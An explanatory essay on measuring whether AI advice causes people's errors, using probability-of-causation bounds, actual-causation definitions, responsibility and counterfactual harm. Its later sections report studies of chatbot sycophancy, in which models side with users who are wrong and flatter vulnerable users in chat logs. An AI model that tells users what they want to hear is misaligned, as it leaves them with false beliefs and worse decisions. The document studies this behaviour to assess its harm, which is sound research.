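Under monotonicity, the attributable fraction is the share of errors that the advice caused. An experiment can refute this assumption by showing that the advice lowers the error rate, but a higher error rate doesn't confirm it, since the advice may have helped some people while harming more. The assumption makes little sense for an AI that is usually right, because correct advice prevents errors. It is more plausible, though not certain, for advice that is known to be wrong.

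If the advice more than doubles the error rate, the probability of necessity exceeds 50% with or without monotonicity, which is why some courts look for a doubled risk. But a smaller increase doesn't show that the probability is below 50%. When errors are rare, the upper bound on the probability is usually 100%. If people err in 2% of cases with the advice and 1.5% without it, the advice could have caused anywhere from a quarter of the errors to all of them. The upper bound is more useful when people often err without the advice. If the error rate is 85% with the advice and 80% without it, the advice caused between 6% and 24% of the errors.

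### Errors after wrong answers from a chatbot

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people answered 68.5% of questions wrongly when the chatbot's answer was wrong, and 54.2% when they had no AI. Access to the wrong answers therefore caused at least 14.3 errors per 100 questions. It caused at most 45.8, because people without AI answered only that many correctly. Dividing by 68.5 gives a probability of necessity between 21% and 67%. If access never prevented an error (monotonicity), the probability is 21%. Without that assumption, we can't tell from the error rates whether access was more likely than not the cause of an error.

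A larger difference in error rates can show that a particular error was probably due to the advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked people about films with no money at stake, 87% of answers were wrong with access to the AI and 40% without it. By the same formula, access caused between 54% and 69% of the errors made with the AI, so it more likely than not caused any particular one.

Researchers can narrow the range with assumptions weaker than monotonicity. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, suggest assuming that people who do badly without a treatment also tend to do badly with it. They study amounts, such as financial losses, where one might ask whether an investor who lost at least £1,000 after taking advice would have lost less than £200 without it. Monotonicity no longer gives a single answer, because assuming that the advice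 never reduces anyone's loss doesn't determine how much it added.

For decisions that are either right or wrong, a similar assumption is that people who err with the AI are no more likely than average to have been right without it. Since 45.8% of unaided answers in Shaw and Nave's study were right, the probability of necessity would then be at most 46%. The assumption is plausible if hard questions stay hard when people have a chatbot, but it would be wrong if the chatbot mainly misled people who would otherwise have answered correctly.

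Alternatively, if access matters only when people consult the chatbot, as assumed earlier, wrong advice caused at most about 25 of the 68.5 errors.

| Assumption | Share of errors due to access |
|---|---|
| None beyond randomization | 21% to 67% |
| People who err with the AI are no more likely than average to be right alone | 21% to 46% |
| Access matters only when people consult the chatbot | 21% to 37% |
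| Wrong advice never prevents an error | 21% |

Under any of the last three assumptions, access is the less likely explanation for a typical error in this study, but randomization doesn't guarantee that any of them is true.

Dawid and colleagues also use data on intermediate steps to narrow a range. In one of their examples, aspirin works only through a step that researchers can measure, and data on that step lower the upper bound for Ann from 100% to 76% while the lower bound stays at 60%. If the treatment can also work in some other way, such data may not help.

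### Advice that helps one group and harms another

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a treatment reduces an outcome overall but causes most of the cases that remain. To apply it to advice, imagine 100 experts and 100 beginners who use the same AI.

| | Errors with advice | Errors without advice | Errors the advice caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 | 10 | 30 to 40 |
| Beginners | 10 | 80 | 0 to 10 |
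| Everyone | 50 | 90 | 30 to 50 |

The advice lowers the overall error rate from 45% to 25%, so the attributable fraction is −80%. From the overall rates alone, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0% to 100%. But the experts made 30 more errors with the advice than they would have without it, so the advice caused at least 30 of the 50 errors, and the probability of necessity is at least 60%. A company could therefore truthfully say that its AI nearly halves the number of errors, even though most of the people who still err would have been right without it. Giving the advice only to beginners would leave 20 errors instead of 50.

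The probability for a particular person depends on what is known about them. If an expert errs, the probability that the advice caused the error is at least 30/40, or 75%. For a beginner, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. If we don't know which group the person belongs to, it is at least 60%.

Data on groups can also show that the assumption of monotonicity is wrong. Suppose, in an example adapted from Dawid and colleagues, that advice raises the error rate from 12% to 60% in one half of the population and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the other. The overall rate doubles from 18% to 36%, so under monotonicity the advice would have caused exactly half of the errors. But in the first half, the advice added 48 errors per 100 people, or 24 per 100 across the whole population. It therefore caused at least 24 of every 36 errors, or 67%.

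Dividing people into groups raises the lower bound only if the treatment makes the outcome more likely in some groups and less likely in others, according to a result by Dawid and Musio that Deja (2026) cites in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*. For instance, if an AI makes people of every age err more often, dividing its users by age won't raise the lower bound, though it may still reduce the upper bound. The groups must be based on characteristics people had before they received the advice, since the advice could affect anything measured later.

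Researchers can use data on these characteristics from different studies. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows how to combine, for example, error rates by age from one dataset with error rates by education from another.

### Adding records of ordinary use

Combining experiments with records of ordinary use can reveal more than either does alone. The experiments show how people decide when the experimenter controls whether they have the AI, and the records show who chooses to ask it and how often they make mistakes.

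A chatbot can cause half of its users' errors even if they err less often than people who don't use it. Suppose 1,000 people face a decision and can ask a chatbot. The 400 who ask it make 120 errors (30%), and the 600 who don't make 240 (40%). Now suppose an experimenter takes the chatbot away from a random sample of the same population, and 30% of them err. If nobody could use the chatbot, we would expect about 300 errors among the 1,000 people. The 600 who didn't ask would decide as before and make 240 of those errors, so the 400 users would make only 60. They actually made 120, so the chatbot caused at least 60 of their errors, or half.

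As a formula,

probability of necessity ≥ (error rate in ordinary use − *u*) / (share of people who ask and err),

which is (0.36 − 0.30)/0.12 = 0.5. Under monotonicity, the probability is exactly this. The experiment doesn't need a group that has to use the chatbot.

Tian and Pearl illustrate the method with an invented lawsuit over a drug, using numbers they admit they contrived. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the trial alone shows only that the drug caused at least 12.5% of the deaths among patients who took it. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who take the drug die, as do 28 of every 1,000 who don't. According to the trial, about 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The patients who avoided it account for all 28, so both patients who died after taking it would have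 lived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%. Terminally ill patients stayed away from the drug, which explains this result.

Shaw and Nave's study can be analysed in the same way, because people with access chose whether to consult the chatbot. Wrong advice was estimated earlier to have caused about a third of the errors in which people followed it, and at most 59%. These figures are Tian and Pearl's bounds for consultation, assuming that everyone who consulted the chatbot but rejected its answer was right. So although access probably didn't cause a typical error, the data can't show whether consulting the chatbot more likely than not caused the error when someone followed its wrong answer.

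Combining experimental and observational data can also show whom to treat first. Deja describes an example by Mueller and colleagues in which a vaccine is scarce and should go to people who would survive only if vaccinated. Based on experimental data alone, these people make up 20% to 57% of older patients and 10% to 55% of younger ones. Adding observational data could narrow the ranges to 20% to 40% for older patients and 40% to 55% for younger ones, in which case the younger patients should come first. A company could similarly work out which of its users most need a warning.

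The method assumes that both kinds of data describe the same population, and that people decide in the same way whether they chose to do without the AI or an experimenter took it away. For example, someone who resents losing a chatbot might try less hard. Deja addresses the population problem with a trial that randomly assigns some people to each treatment and lets another random group choose. The Behavioural Insights Team's experiment had a similar structure, but its groups may no longer have been comparable after uneven dropout.

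### How many people a study needs

These calculations can be very sensitive to chance. In the drug example, if the death rate without the drug were 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 100% to zero.

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate how much data researchers need to estimate bounds on *c*, the share of all cases in which a treatment causes the outcome. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, researchers need, in the worst case, 1,921 people in an experiment and 1,921 observational records. An earlier method required 6,147 of each. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred were often enough to bring the average error below 5 points. But overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average, so a single study of this size could still be far off.

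Estimating the probability of necessity usually takes much more data, because its formula divides by the share of people who had both the treatment and the outcome. In the example of 1,000 people, only 12% asked the chatbot and erred, so misestimating the overall error rate by one percentage point moves the lower bound by about eight points. By the usual approximation for large samples, estimating that bound to within five points would take about 42,000 people without the chatbot and 42,000 records of ordinary use.

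Dividing people into groups further increases the number of cases needed. Deja cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics, which have 32,768 possible combinations. Even with five million experimental and five million observational cases, only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both datasets.

Small groups also bias the estimated lower bound upward. Even if the advice has no effect on anyone, people in some groups will by chance make more errors with it than without it, and the formula counts the difference as errors that the advice caused. It doesn't subtract anything for groups that happen to make fewer errors, so the estimate tends to be above zero. Zhang and colleagues provide confidence intervals that work if few people belong to groups in which the effect is close to zero. Deja sorts people into a few groups, using one part of the data to form the groups and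 another to estimate the bounds. In simulations with 1,500 people, this narrowed the bounds 80% to 85% as much as was possible with all the recorded characteristics.

### Counterfactual harm

Computer scientists have used the same comparison to design systems that cause fewer errors. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm of an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. Harm counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, and benefit counts only those in which they would have been worse off. If a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and the default is no advice, the expected harm is the share of cases in which the advice causes an error. The expected benefit is the share in which it prevents one, and subtracting the expected harm from it gives the average effect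 of the advice.

Their example is a disease that kills half of the people who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Half of the patients cured by each treatment would have died without it, so the benefit is 30% for the first and 40% for the second. The first treatment kills no one, so its harm is zero. Half of the patients who die after the second would have survived without it, so its harm is 10%.

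Someone who cares only about how many patients survive should be indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer the one that never harms a patient, and propose giving harm extra weight. Suppose the advice in the 100-case example prevents 14 errors and causes 12. It does slightly more good than harm if both count equally, but if causing an error is 50% worse than failing to prevent one, the balance is 14 − 1.5 × 12 = −4, and the advice isn't worth giving. If the advice instead prevents two errors and causes none, it is worth giving however much weight harm receives.

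Richens and colleagues also apply their definition of harm to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In their model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% but the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%. This result depends on assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses that can't be fully tested with the trial data.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) estimates harm before anyone uses a system. The systems it studies give a person a shortlist of possible answers and require them to choose from it. If the shortlist omits the right answer, the person must answer wrongly, so the system harms anyone who would have answered correctly without it. Researchers can therefore count some of the harm using only the shortlists and people's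 unaided answers.

The shortlist might also mislead someone when it includes the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues offer two assumptions about such cases. The stronger is that removing wrong options never turns a right choice into a wrong one, so all the harm comes from shortlists that omit the right answer. Nobody can verify this, because it compares two choices by the same person on the same case, and only one of them can be observed. The weaker assumption is that removing wrong options doesn't lower people's average accuracy, which an experiment can check.

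Suppose a person working alone is right on 77 of 100 images, and the shortlist omits the right answer for five images, including two of those 77. Under the stronger assumption, the system harms the person in 2% of cases. Under the weaker one, the figure is between 2% and 22%. When the shortlist includes the right answer, the weaker assumption limits the person to about 20 errors with the system, because they get 20 of those images wrong alone. Those errors could all be on images they would have got right alone, which is why the upper limit is 22%.

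Straitouri and colleagues tested their method on noisy photographs, using 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had shortlists. Assuming that removing wrong options never misleads anyone, they found that every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate systems harmed people in more than 1% of cases, so a developer who wanted to keep harm below 1% would have to accept lower accuracy. The method doesn't apply directly to a chatbot, whose users can reject a wrong answer and give a right one.

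### Dawid's objection to counterfactuals

All of these probabilities concern both the aided and the unaided decision, and nobody can observe the two together. The statistician Philip Dawid, a co-author of *The Probability of Causation*, published a criticism of counterfactuals in 2000. One objection associated with him is that no experiment can test a claim about the two outcomes jointly. If one statistician believes wrong answers caused 15 errors per 100 questions in Shaw and Nave's study and another believes they caused 45, more data of the same kind would never settle their disagreement.

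Bounds avoid much of this problem because they depend only on quantities that researchers can observe. The range from 21% to 67% follows from two measured error rates and the fact that probabilities can't be negative. Another experiment could show that either rate is wrong, and the range would then change. Both statisticians can accept the range without agreeing on a number within it. Dawid and colleagues use bounds themselves. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says that questions about the causes of effects involve "too many ambiguities", but that he hasn't been able to escape counterfactuals, "which annoys me".

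The bounds still assume that there is a fact about what each person would have decided without the advice. Dawid and colleagues ask whether that assumption is meaningful. Perhaps a person's decision depends partly on chance, so that the same woman facing the same case would err 30% of the time alone and 60% of the time with the advice. Suppose she had the advice and erred. If chance operates independently in the two situations, the probability that she would have been right alone is 70%. But if the same luck would have affected her either way, she would also have erred alone in half of the cases where she errs with the advice, so the probability is 50%.

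Dawid and Musio explain that the standard way to calculate a probability of causation holds such background conditions fixed. It uses what happened to update the probabilities of those conditions, then changes only the treatment. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes how Robins and Greenland, who defended counterfactuals against Dawid's criticism, allowed for chance and added an independence assumption. The woman's error rates put the probability between 50% and 100%, a range that includes both answers. Choosing a single number requires an assumption about her luck that no experiment can test.

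## When the but-for test gives the wrong answer

The probability of necessity relies on the but-for test, the rule that advice caused an error only if the error would not have happened without it. But advice can seem to have caused an error that would have happened anyway. Suppose a company defends its chatbot with this argument:

1. Advice causes an error only if the person would not have made the error without it.
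2. This person would have made the same error without our chatbot's advice.
3. Therefore, our chatbot's advice did not cause the error.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Experiments on advice mostly bear on the second premise, because they show how often people make mistakes without the AI. The first premise is the but-for test, and someone can reject it while accepting the second.

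### Two advisers, late advice and confirmation

Nadia takes a blood thinner, and combining it with ibuprofen could make her bleed internally. She has a headache and asks a chatbot and her friend Tom whether she can take ibuprofen. Both tell her it is safe, so she takes it. Either answer alone would have convinced her, but if she had received neither, she would have taken paracetamol.

If either Tom or the chatbot had not advised her, she would have followed the other. By the company's argument, neither caused her error, although she would have decided correctly without advice from either. Such cases could easily arise when chatbots make the same mistake, as three recent models did on the film question about a vehicle. Each company could then say the user would have got the same wrong answer from a competitor.

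Now suppose Nadia reads the chatbot's answer at noon and takes the ibuprofen at once. Tom's message, with the same wrong advice, arrives ten minutes later. If she hadn't asked the chatbot, she would have waited for Tom's message and followed his advice. The chatbot's advice fails the but-for test again, even though it was the only advice she had seen when she took the tablet. It would pass if we treated an error at noon and an error at ten past as different errors, but then a phone call that delayed her by a minute would also count as a cause of her error.

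Finally, suppose Tom isn't involved, and Nadia is already inclined to take the ibuprofen because it has never done her any harm. The chatbot tells her to go ahead. Its reassurance passes the but-for test if she would otherwise have had doubts and phoned a pharmacist, and fails if she would have taken the tablet anyway. Failing isn't obviously the wrong result here, because she may have barely glanced at the answer, though it may also have convinced her as fully as Tom's would have.

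The but-for test is still useful to a regulator who only wants fewer errors, because it shows that removing the chatbot would not have prevented Nadia's error in the first two cases. But it is a poor test of whether the chatbot contributed to what she did.

### Holding other facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause", meaning the cause of one particular event. They also ask what would happen without the advice, but let other facts differ from what happened. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of the definition, each of which describes a case with variables and equations. Let *C* be 1 if the chatbot tells Nadia that ibuprofen is safe, *T* be 1 if Tom does, and *E* be 1 if she takes it. Since either answer is enough,

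*E* = max(*C*, *T*).

In the actual case, all three variables are 1. Changing *C* to 0 leaves *E* at 1, so the chatbot's advice fails the but-for test. Under the two older versions of the definition, we can first set *T* to 0, as if Tom had not given his advice. Nadia then takes the ibuprofen if the chatbot says it is safe and doesn't otherwise, so the chatbot's advice is a cause of her error. Tom's advice is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

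Advice is a cause under these versions if it meets three conditions:

- The person received the advice and made the error.
- Under some suitable setting of the other facts, the person errs with the advice and does not err without it.
- The cause includes nothing unnecessary. "The chatbot's advice and the rain outside" is not a cause.

The word "suitable" rules out events like Tom's late message. If we could simply suppose that the chatbot had said nothing, his message would make the difference too, and we would have to call it a cause of something Nadia had already done. Halpern and Pearl prevent this by adding variables for the steps in between. Nadia acts on the chatbot's answer if she gets one, and acts on Tom's only if she hasn't acted on the chatbot's. In fact, she never acted on Tom's. The older versions of their definition count his message as a cause only if she still errs with his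 advice whichever of these intermediate facts we restore. If the chatbot says nothing and we restore the fact that she didn't act on Tom's message, she doesn't take the ibuprofen, so his message is not a cause.

The 2015 version is simpler, because it lets us hold other facts only at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Nadia didn't act on Tom's late message and remove the chatbot's answer, she doesn't take the tablet, so the chatbot's advice is a cause. But when both advisers answer in time, Nadia actually has Tom's advice, so removing only the chatbot's answer changes nothing. We have to remove both answers, so together they are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this version.

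Halpern also proves that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions. Errors that would not have happened without the advice therefore still count as caused by it, and the definitions can only add some of the errors that would have happened anyway. This makes the probability of necessity a lower bound on the share of errors to which the advice contributed in this wider sense.

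### A degree of responsibility

Calling both answers causes doesn't show how much each mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the error depends on that cause. When the chatbot and Tom both answer in time, one fact must change, namely Tom's advice. So *k* is 1, and the chatbot's degree of responsibility is 1/2, as is Tom's. If three friends had also given the same bad advice as Tom and the chatbot, all four friends' answers would have to change, and the chatbot's degree would be 1/5. Advice that passes the but-for test has a degree of 1, and advice that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

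These degrees aren't shares of a total. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people must switch before one voter's choice becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and to 11/6 in the second. A degree of 1/2 isn't a probability either, so it doesn't mean that the advice had a 50% chance of causing the error.

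For Tom's late message, the chatbot's degree depends on which situations we allow. If we may suppose that Nadia reads his message and ignores it, the degree is 1, because no fact has to change from its actual value. But the story says she would have followed Tom. If we rule out her ignoring it as unreasonable, we must remove his message, and the degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach the same two answers for a standard example in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have.

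An inclination to err can be stronger or weaker. Halpern considers two companies that release 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, killing the fish if the total reaches some threshold. Similarly, suppose Nadia's own inclination contributes 100 points of conviction, the chatbot's reassurance contributes 60, and she takes the ibuprofen if the total reaches a threshold.

| Points needed | What is enough | Is the reassurance a cause? | Its degree of responsibility |
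|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Only both together | Yes, by the but-for test | 1 |
| 80 | Her inclination alone | Not in the 2015 version; in the older ones, only if her inclination could have been weaker | 0 or 1/2 |
| 50 | Either alone | Yes in the older versions, part of a cause in the 2015 one | 1/2 |

If the threshold is 80, the older versions allow us to suppose that her inclination had been worth 50 points, in which case the reassurance would have been decisive. It seems odd for the verdict on the chatbot to depend on how strong her inclination might have been, and Halpern admits that the right answer isn't clear.

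### Objections to actual causation

Under these definitions, what counts as a cause depends on the model, and two people can choose different models of the same events. Suppose the lawyer for Nadia's insurer adds a variable for "she takes the ibuprofen on Tom's word alone", which is 1 only if Tom says it is safe and the chatbot doesn't. In this model, she takes the tablet if the chatbot says it is safe or if the new variable is 1. The equations predict the same decision as before for every combination of advice. But the new variable is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, removing the chatbot's answer prevents the error. Under the 2015 version, the chatbot's advice is now a cause and Tom's isn't part of one. The company's lawyer could add a similar variable to make Tom's advice the cause instead.

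Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model best represents the world, as lawyers already do. That is a good answer when the models make different predictions, but it is less convincing when they agree on every decision Nadia might make, because no experiment on her decisions could then show which is better. We would have to choose between them using evidence about how she reached her decision, or based on what we care about.

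Equations alone also seem insufficient to identify causes. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people wouldn't say that the antidote caused the survival, but the older versions count it as a cause because it would have made the difference if there had been poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls this sort of problem a serious defect and fixes it by adding information about what is normal. In the later form of this fix, only situations at least as normal as the actual one can show that something is a cause. Someone then has to decide what is normal. If people routinely get bad medical advice from friends, that fact becomes part of the argument about whether the chatbot caused Nadia's error.

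Christopher Hitchcock gave a stranger counterexample, in which the assassin adds the poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, although the bodyguard only removed a danger he had created. Jonathan Livengood pointed out that if one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, the older versions rightly don't count the two opposing voters as causes of the victory, but they do count them if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes. The 2015 version avoids this result, but Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. He can only test definitions on examples, which helps little if people disagree about the examples.

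The definitions are also harder to apply in practice than the but-for test, because they require knowledge of more decisions that nobody observed. To apply the test to the chatbot, we need to know only what Nadia would have done with Tom's advice alone. To show that the chatbot contributed even though its advice fails the test, we also need to know what she would have done with the chatbot's advice alone and with no advice.

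### What each party could foresee

Causing an error is different from being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should expect to have, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

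Suppose a company knows that its chatbot gives wrong answers about ibuprofen. The company believes that half of the people who get one will rely on it alone, a quarter will hear the same thing from a friend, and a quarter will ignore it. Its degree of blame for an error by one of these people is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625. If the company doesn't know about the wrong answers, its degree of blame could be zero. A lawyer might argue that the company should have tested for them, and calculate blame from what it would then have known. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation. They leave out intentions and what else someone could have done, both of which matter for moral judgments.

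Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, divide responsibility for errors between a human and an AI. In their setup, the AI decides a case itself when it is confident and otherwise refers it to a human. They call an error avoidable if the human, deciding alone, would have been right, and inevitable if the human would have been wrong too. Their example is a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays.

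| Error | Did the AI refer the case? | Who is responsible | Number in the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for referring cases | 73 |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for referring cases | 83 |
| Inevitable | Yes | The human | 2 |

By the but-for test, the AI's failure to refer cases caused only the 73 avoidable errors, or 46% of the 158. Qi and colleagues hold the AI and its designers responsible for 156. They justify the additional 83 by the "expected epistemic level", their term for what a responsible AI should take into account. When it decided, the AI could not know that the human would also be wrong, so it should have referred the case. Similarly, a chatbot that is unsure about ibuprofen should tell Nadia to ask a pharmacist, even if it turns out that the pharmacist would have made the same mistake.

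The numbers only illustrate the method, because the "human" in the X-ray example was a stronger AI model. The AI also made decisions itself instead of advising someone, so Qi and colleagues didn't have to account for a user who could have rejected a wrong answer. Their measure of overall blameworthiness can miss errors the AI caused, because it is based on the increase in the probability of error compared with the human alone. It has a minimum of zero, and they reduce it if the system saves time or money. An AI that lowers errors from 30 to 28 per 100 cases has no blameworthiness by this measure, even if its advice caused 12 of the 28.

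### Harm without the but-for test

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use actual causation to measure how much harm an action does. They compare how good the outcome was for the person (*u*) with how good it would have been under an alternative action (*v*) and with a default level (*d*) that the person could reasonably expect. If the action caused the worse outcome,

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *v*) − *u*).

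Beckers and colleagues use the largest value that any alternative action gives. Suppose good health is worth 1 to Nadia, internal bleeding is worth 0.4, and the default is good health. If she bleeds after acting on the chatbot's answer just before Tom's message arrives, the chatbot has done 0.6 of harm, although she would have bled anyway. But because they use the 2015 definition of cause, neither answer alone is a cause in the simple model when both advisers answer in time, so only the two answers together do harm.

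The choice of definition also changes the results for two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With no treatment as the default, the but-for test gives a harm of 0% for the first and 10% for the second. Beckers and colleagues get 16% and 20%. The second treatment kills 20% of patients before the disease can, so it causes all of those deaths, even of patients the disease would have killed. The first leaves 20% to die, and if the two treatments work independently, the second would have cured 80% of them. Giving these patients the first treatment instead of the second therefore caused 16% of all patients to die.

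Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The same objection applies to advice, since a chatbot that refuses every question would never do harm if the default were no advice. Under their definition, a refusal can do harm if a correct answer would have prevented the error. But their results depend heavily on the default. In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable, while surgery would probably cure the patient but might be fatal. Surgery does less expected harm if the default is full health and the risk of death is low, but medication does less if the default is the patient's present condition.

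### When the advice repeats the user's own view

Nadia's inclination may influence the chatbot's reassurance, although the two have so far been treated as separate influences. If she asks, "Ibuprofen is fine with my tablets, isn't it?", the chatbot may say yes because she seems to want that answer. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

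Suppose Nadia's inclination would have been enough by itself, and the chatbot simply repeats whatever she is inclined to believe. Changing her inclination would also change the chatbot's answer, so her inclination passes the but-for test. Under the 2015 version of the definition, the chatbot's answer is not part of a cause, but the same wrong answer from a friend who reached it independently would be.

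That result comes from comparing the chatbot's "yes" only with silence. If a clear "no" would have stopped Nadia, then the chatbot did cause her error relative to correct advice. A company might therefore truthfully say that its chatbot only told people what they already believed, even though a correct answer would have changed many of their minds.

Conversations are harder still to analyse, because each question influences the next answer and each answer influences the next question. Halpern considers only models without feedback, in which one variable can't both affect another and depend on it. A researcher can meet this requirement by giving every message its own variable, but then has to work out how Nadia would have continued the conversation after each answer she might have received.

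An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning whether the AI agrees. Cheng and colleagues did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four personal conflicts taken from the forum, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or, like the forum's users, disapproved of it. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to their 2025 preprint, the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, with 95% intervals.

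| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

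Neither a friendly tone nor the label significantly changed these ratings, although people trusted the reply more if they thought a person had written it. Approval had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Participants often called the approving AI "objective" or "fair", so some may have mistaken their own view for a second opinion. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologized or admitted fault after approval, compared with 75% after disapproval.

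The experiments show that an AI's agreement can change what people intend to do, but not how much agreement adds to a view they already hold. Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without a reply, and no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference they measured could therefore come from approval making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them doubt themselves, or both. The mammogram study has the same limitation because it had no unaided readings. Maier and colleagues' donation experiment did include a group without advice. The chatbot usually supported what people were inclined to do, but donations didn't detectably change.

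We also don't know how many of the changes in the live conversations were errors. The forum's verdict is an imperfect standard for judging the imagined conflicts, but nobody independently judged the real ones, and some people may have been right not to apologize. Because participants steered the live conversations themselves, the randomization shows the effect of telling the AI to approve or disapprove, not the effect of any particular reply.

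## Reconstructing the unaided decision from records

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Omar that he will owe no tax if he cashes in his pension early. He cashes it in and gets a large tax bill. No experiment was run to show whether he would have done so anyway, but an investigator can look at the conversation, his emails and searches, and his own account of the decision. She can also ask an expert, put the same decision to other people, or compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. Some of this evidence tends to exaggerate the AI's influence, and some tends to hide it.

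### Chat logs

A log shows what the chatbot told Omar and when. If he sent the form before he asked, the answer can't have caused his decision. His wording may also show which way he was leaning. But the log can't show what he would have done without the conversation.

Logs can also make advice look more influential than it was. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, the chatbot shared more facts than the human advisers, and more often gave an opinion and justified its recommendations. People also found it more convincing. Someone who read only the logs would probably have guessed that it changed people's minds, but their donations did not detectably differ from those of people who had no advice.

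In the largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Logs rarely show a person's values or later actions, so the researchers mainly counted conversations that could lead to disempowerment, though they also searched for signs that it had happened.

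| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude had drafted | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that wasn't their own | None |

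Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people may act on an answer and never return to say so. That is reasonable as an estimate of how often people ended up with false beliefs or regrets, but it doesn't show that Claude caused at least that many. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and some of these people would have believed and done the same things without it. A user who writes "you made me do stupid things" may be wrong about the cause.

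Complaints are also an unreliable way to find harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of a newly adopted false belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average, while those with signs of regretted actions received a much lower share. A company that looked for harm only among unhappy users would miss people who still believed the error.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. But the study had no logs from similar people who came to no harm. If chatbots are just as sycophantic with those people, the 80% figure is little help in identifying what caused the harm. Declarations of romantic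 interest were more common in longer conversations, and the paper acknowledges that such messages could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

### Drafts, searches and memories

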